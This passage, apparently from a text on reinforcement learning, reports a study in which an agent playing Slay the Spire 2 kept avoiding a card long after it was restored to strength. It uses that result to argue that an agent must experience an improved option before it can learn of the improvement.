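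If the agent does not take the action more often, it may not have learned that the outcome has improved. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed an agent that plays the card game *Slay the Spire 2* through changes to the game's rules. The agent had taken one card three times out of four, but stopped after an update weakened the card. After the researchers restored the original rule, the agent did not take the card in any of 156 chances.

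With further training, the agent kept avoiding the card for about 200 million decisions. Its preference for the card began to recover only because the game occasionally put a copy in its hand during a fight, and after 400 to 500 million decisions the preference was about half as strong as before. Another update strengthened 12 cards, and after 300 million decisions the agent still almost never took eight of them. The agent was learning throughout, so this was not an extinction test, but even a learning agent can't discover that an option has improved if it never tries it. In the maze, the experimenter should therefore start the agent beside the gate with a ticket in hand, so that it experiences the higher reward before the test.
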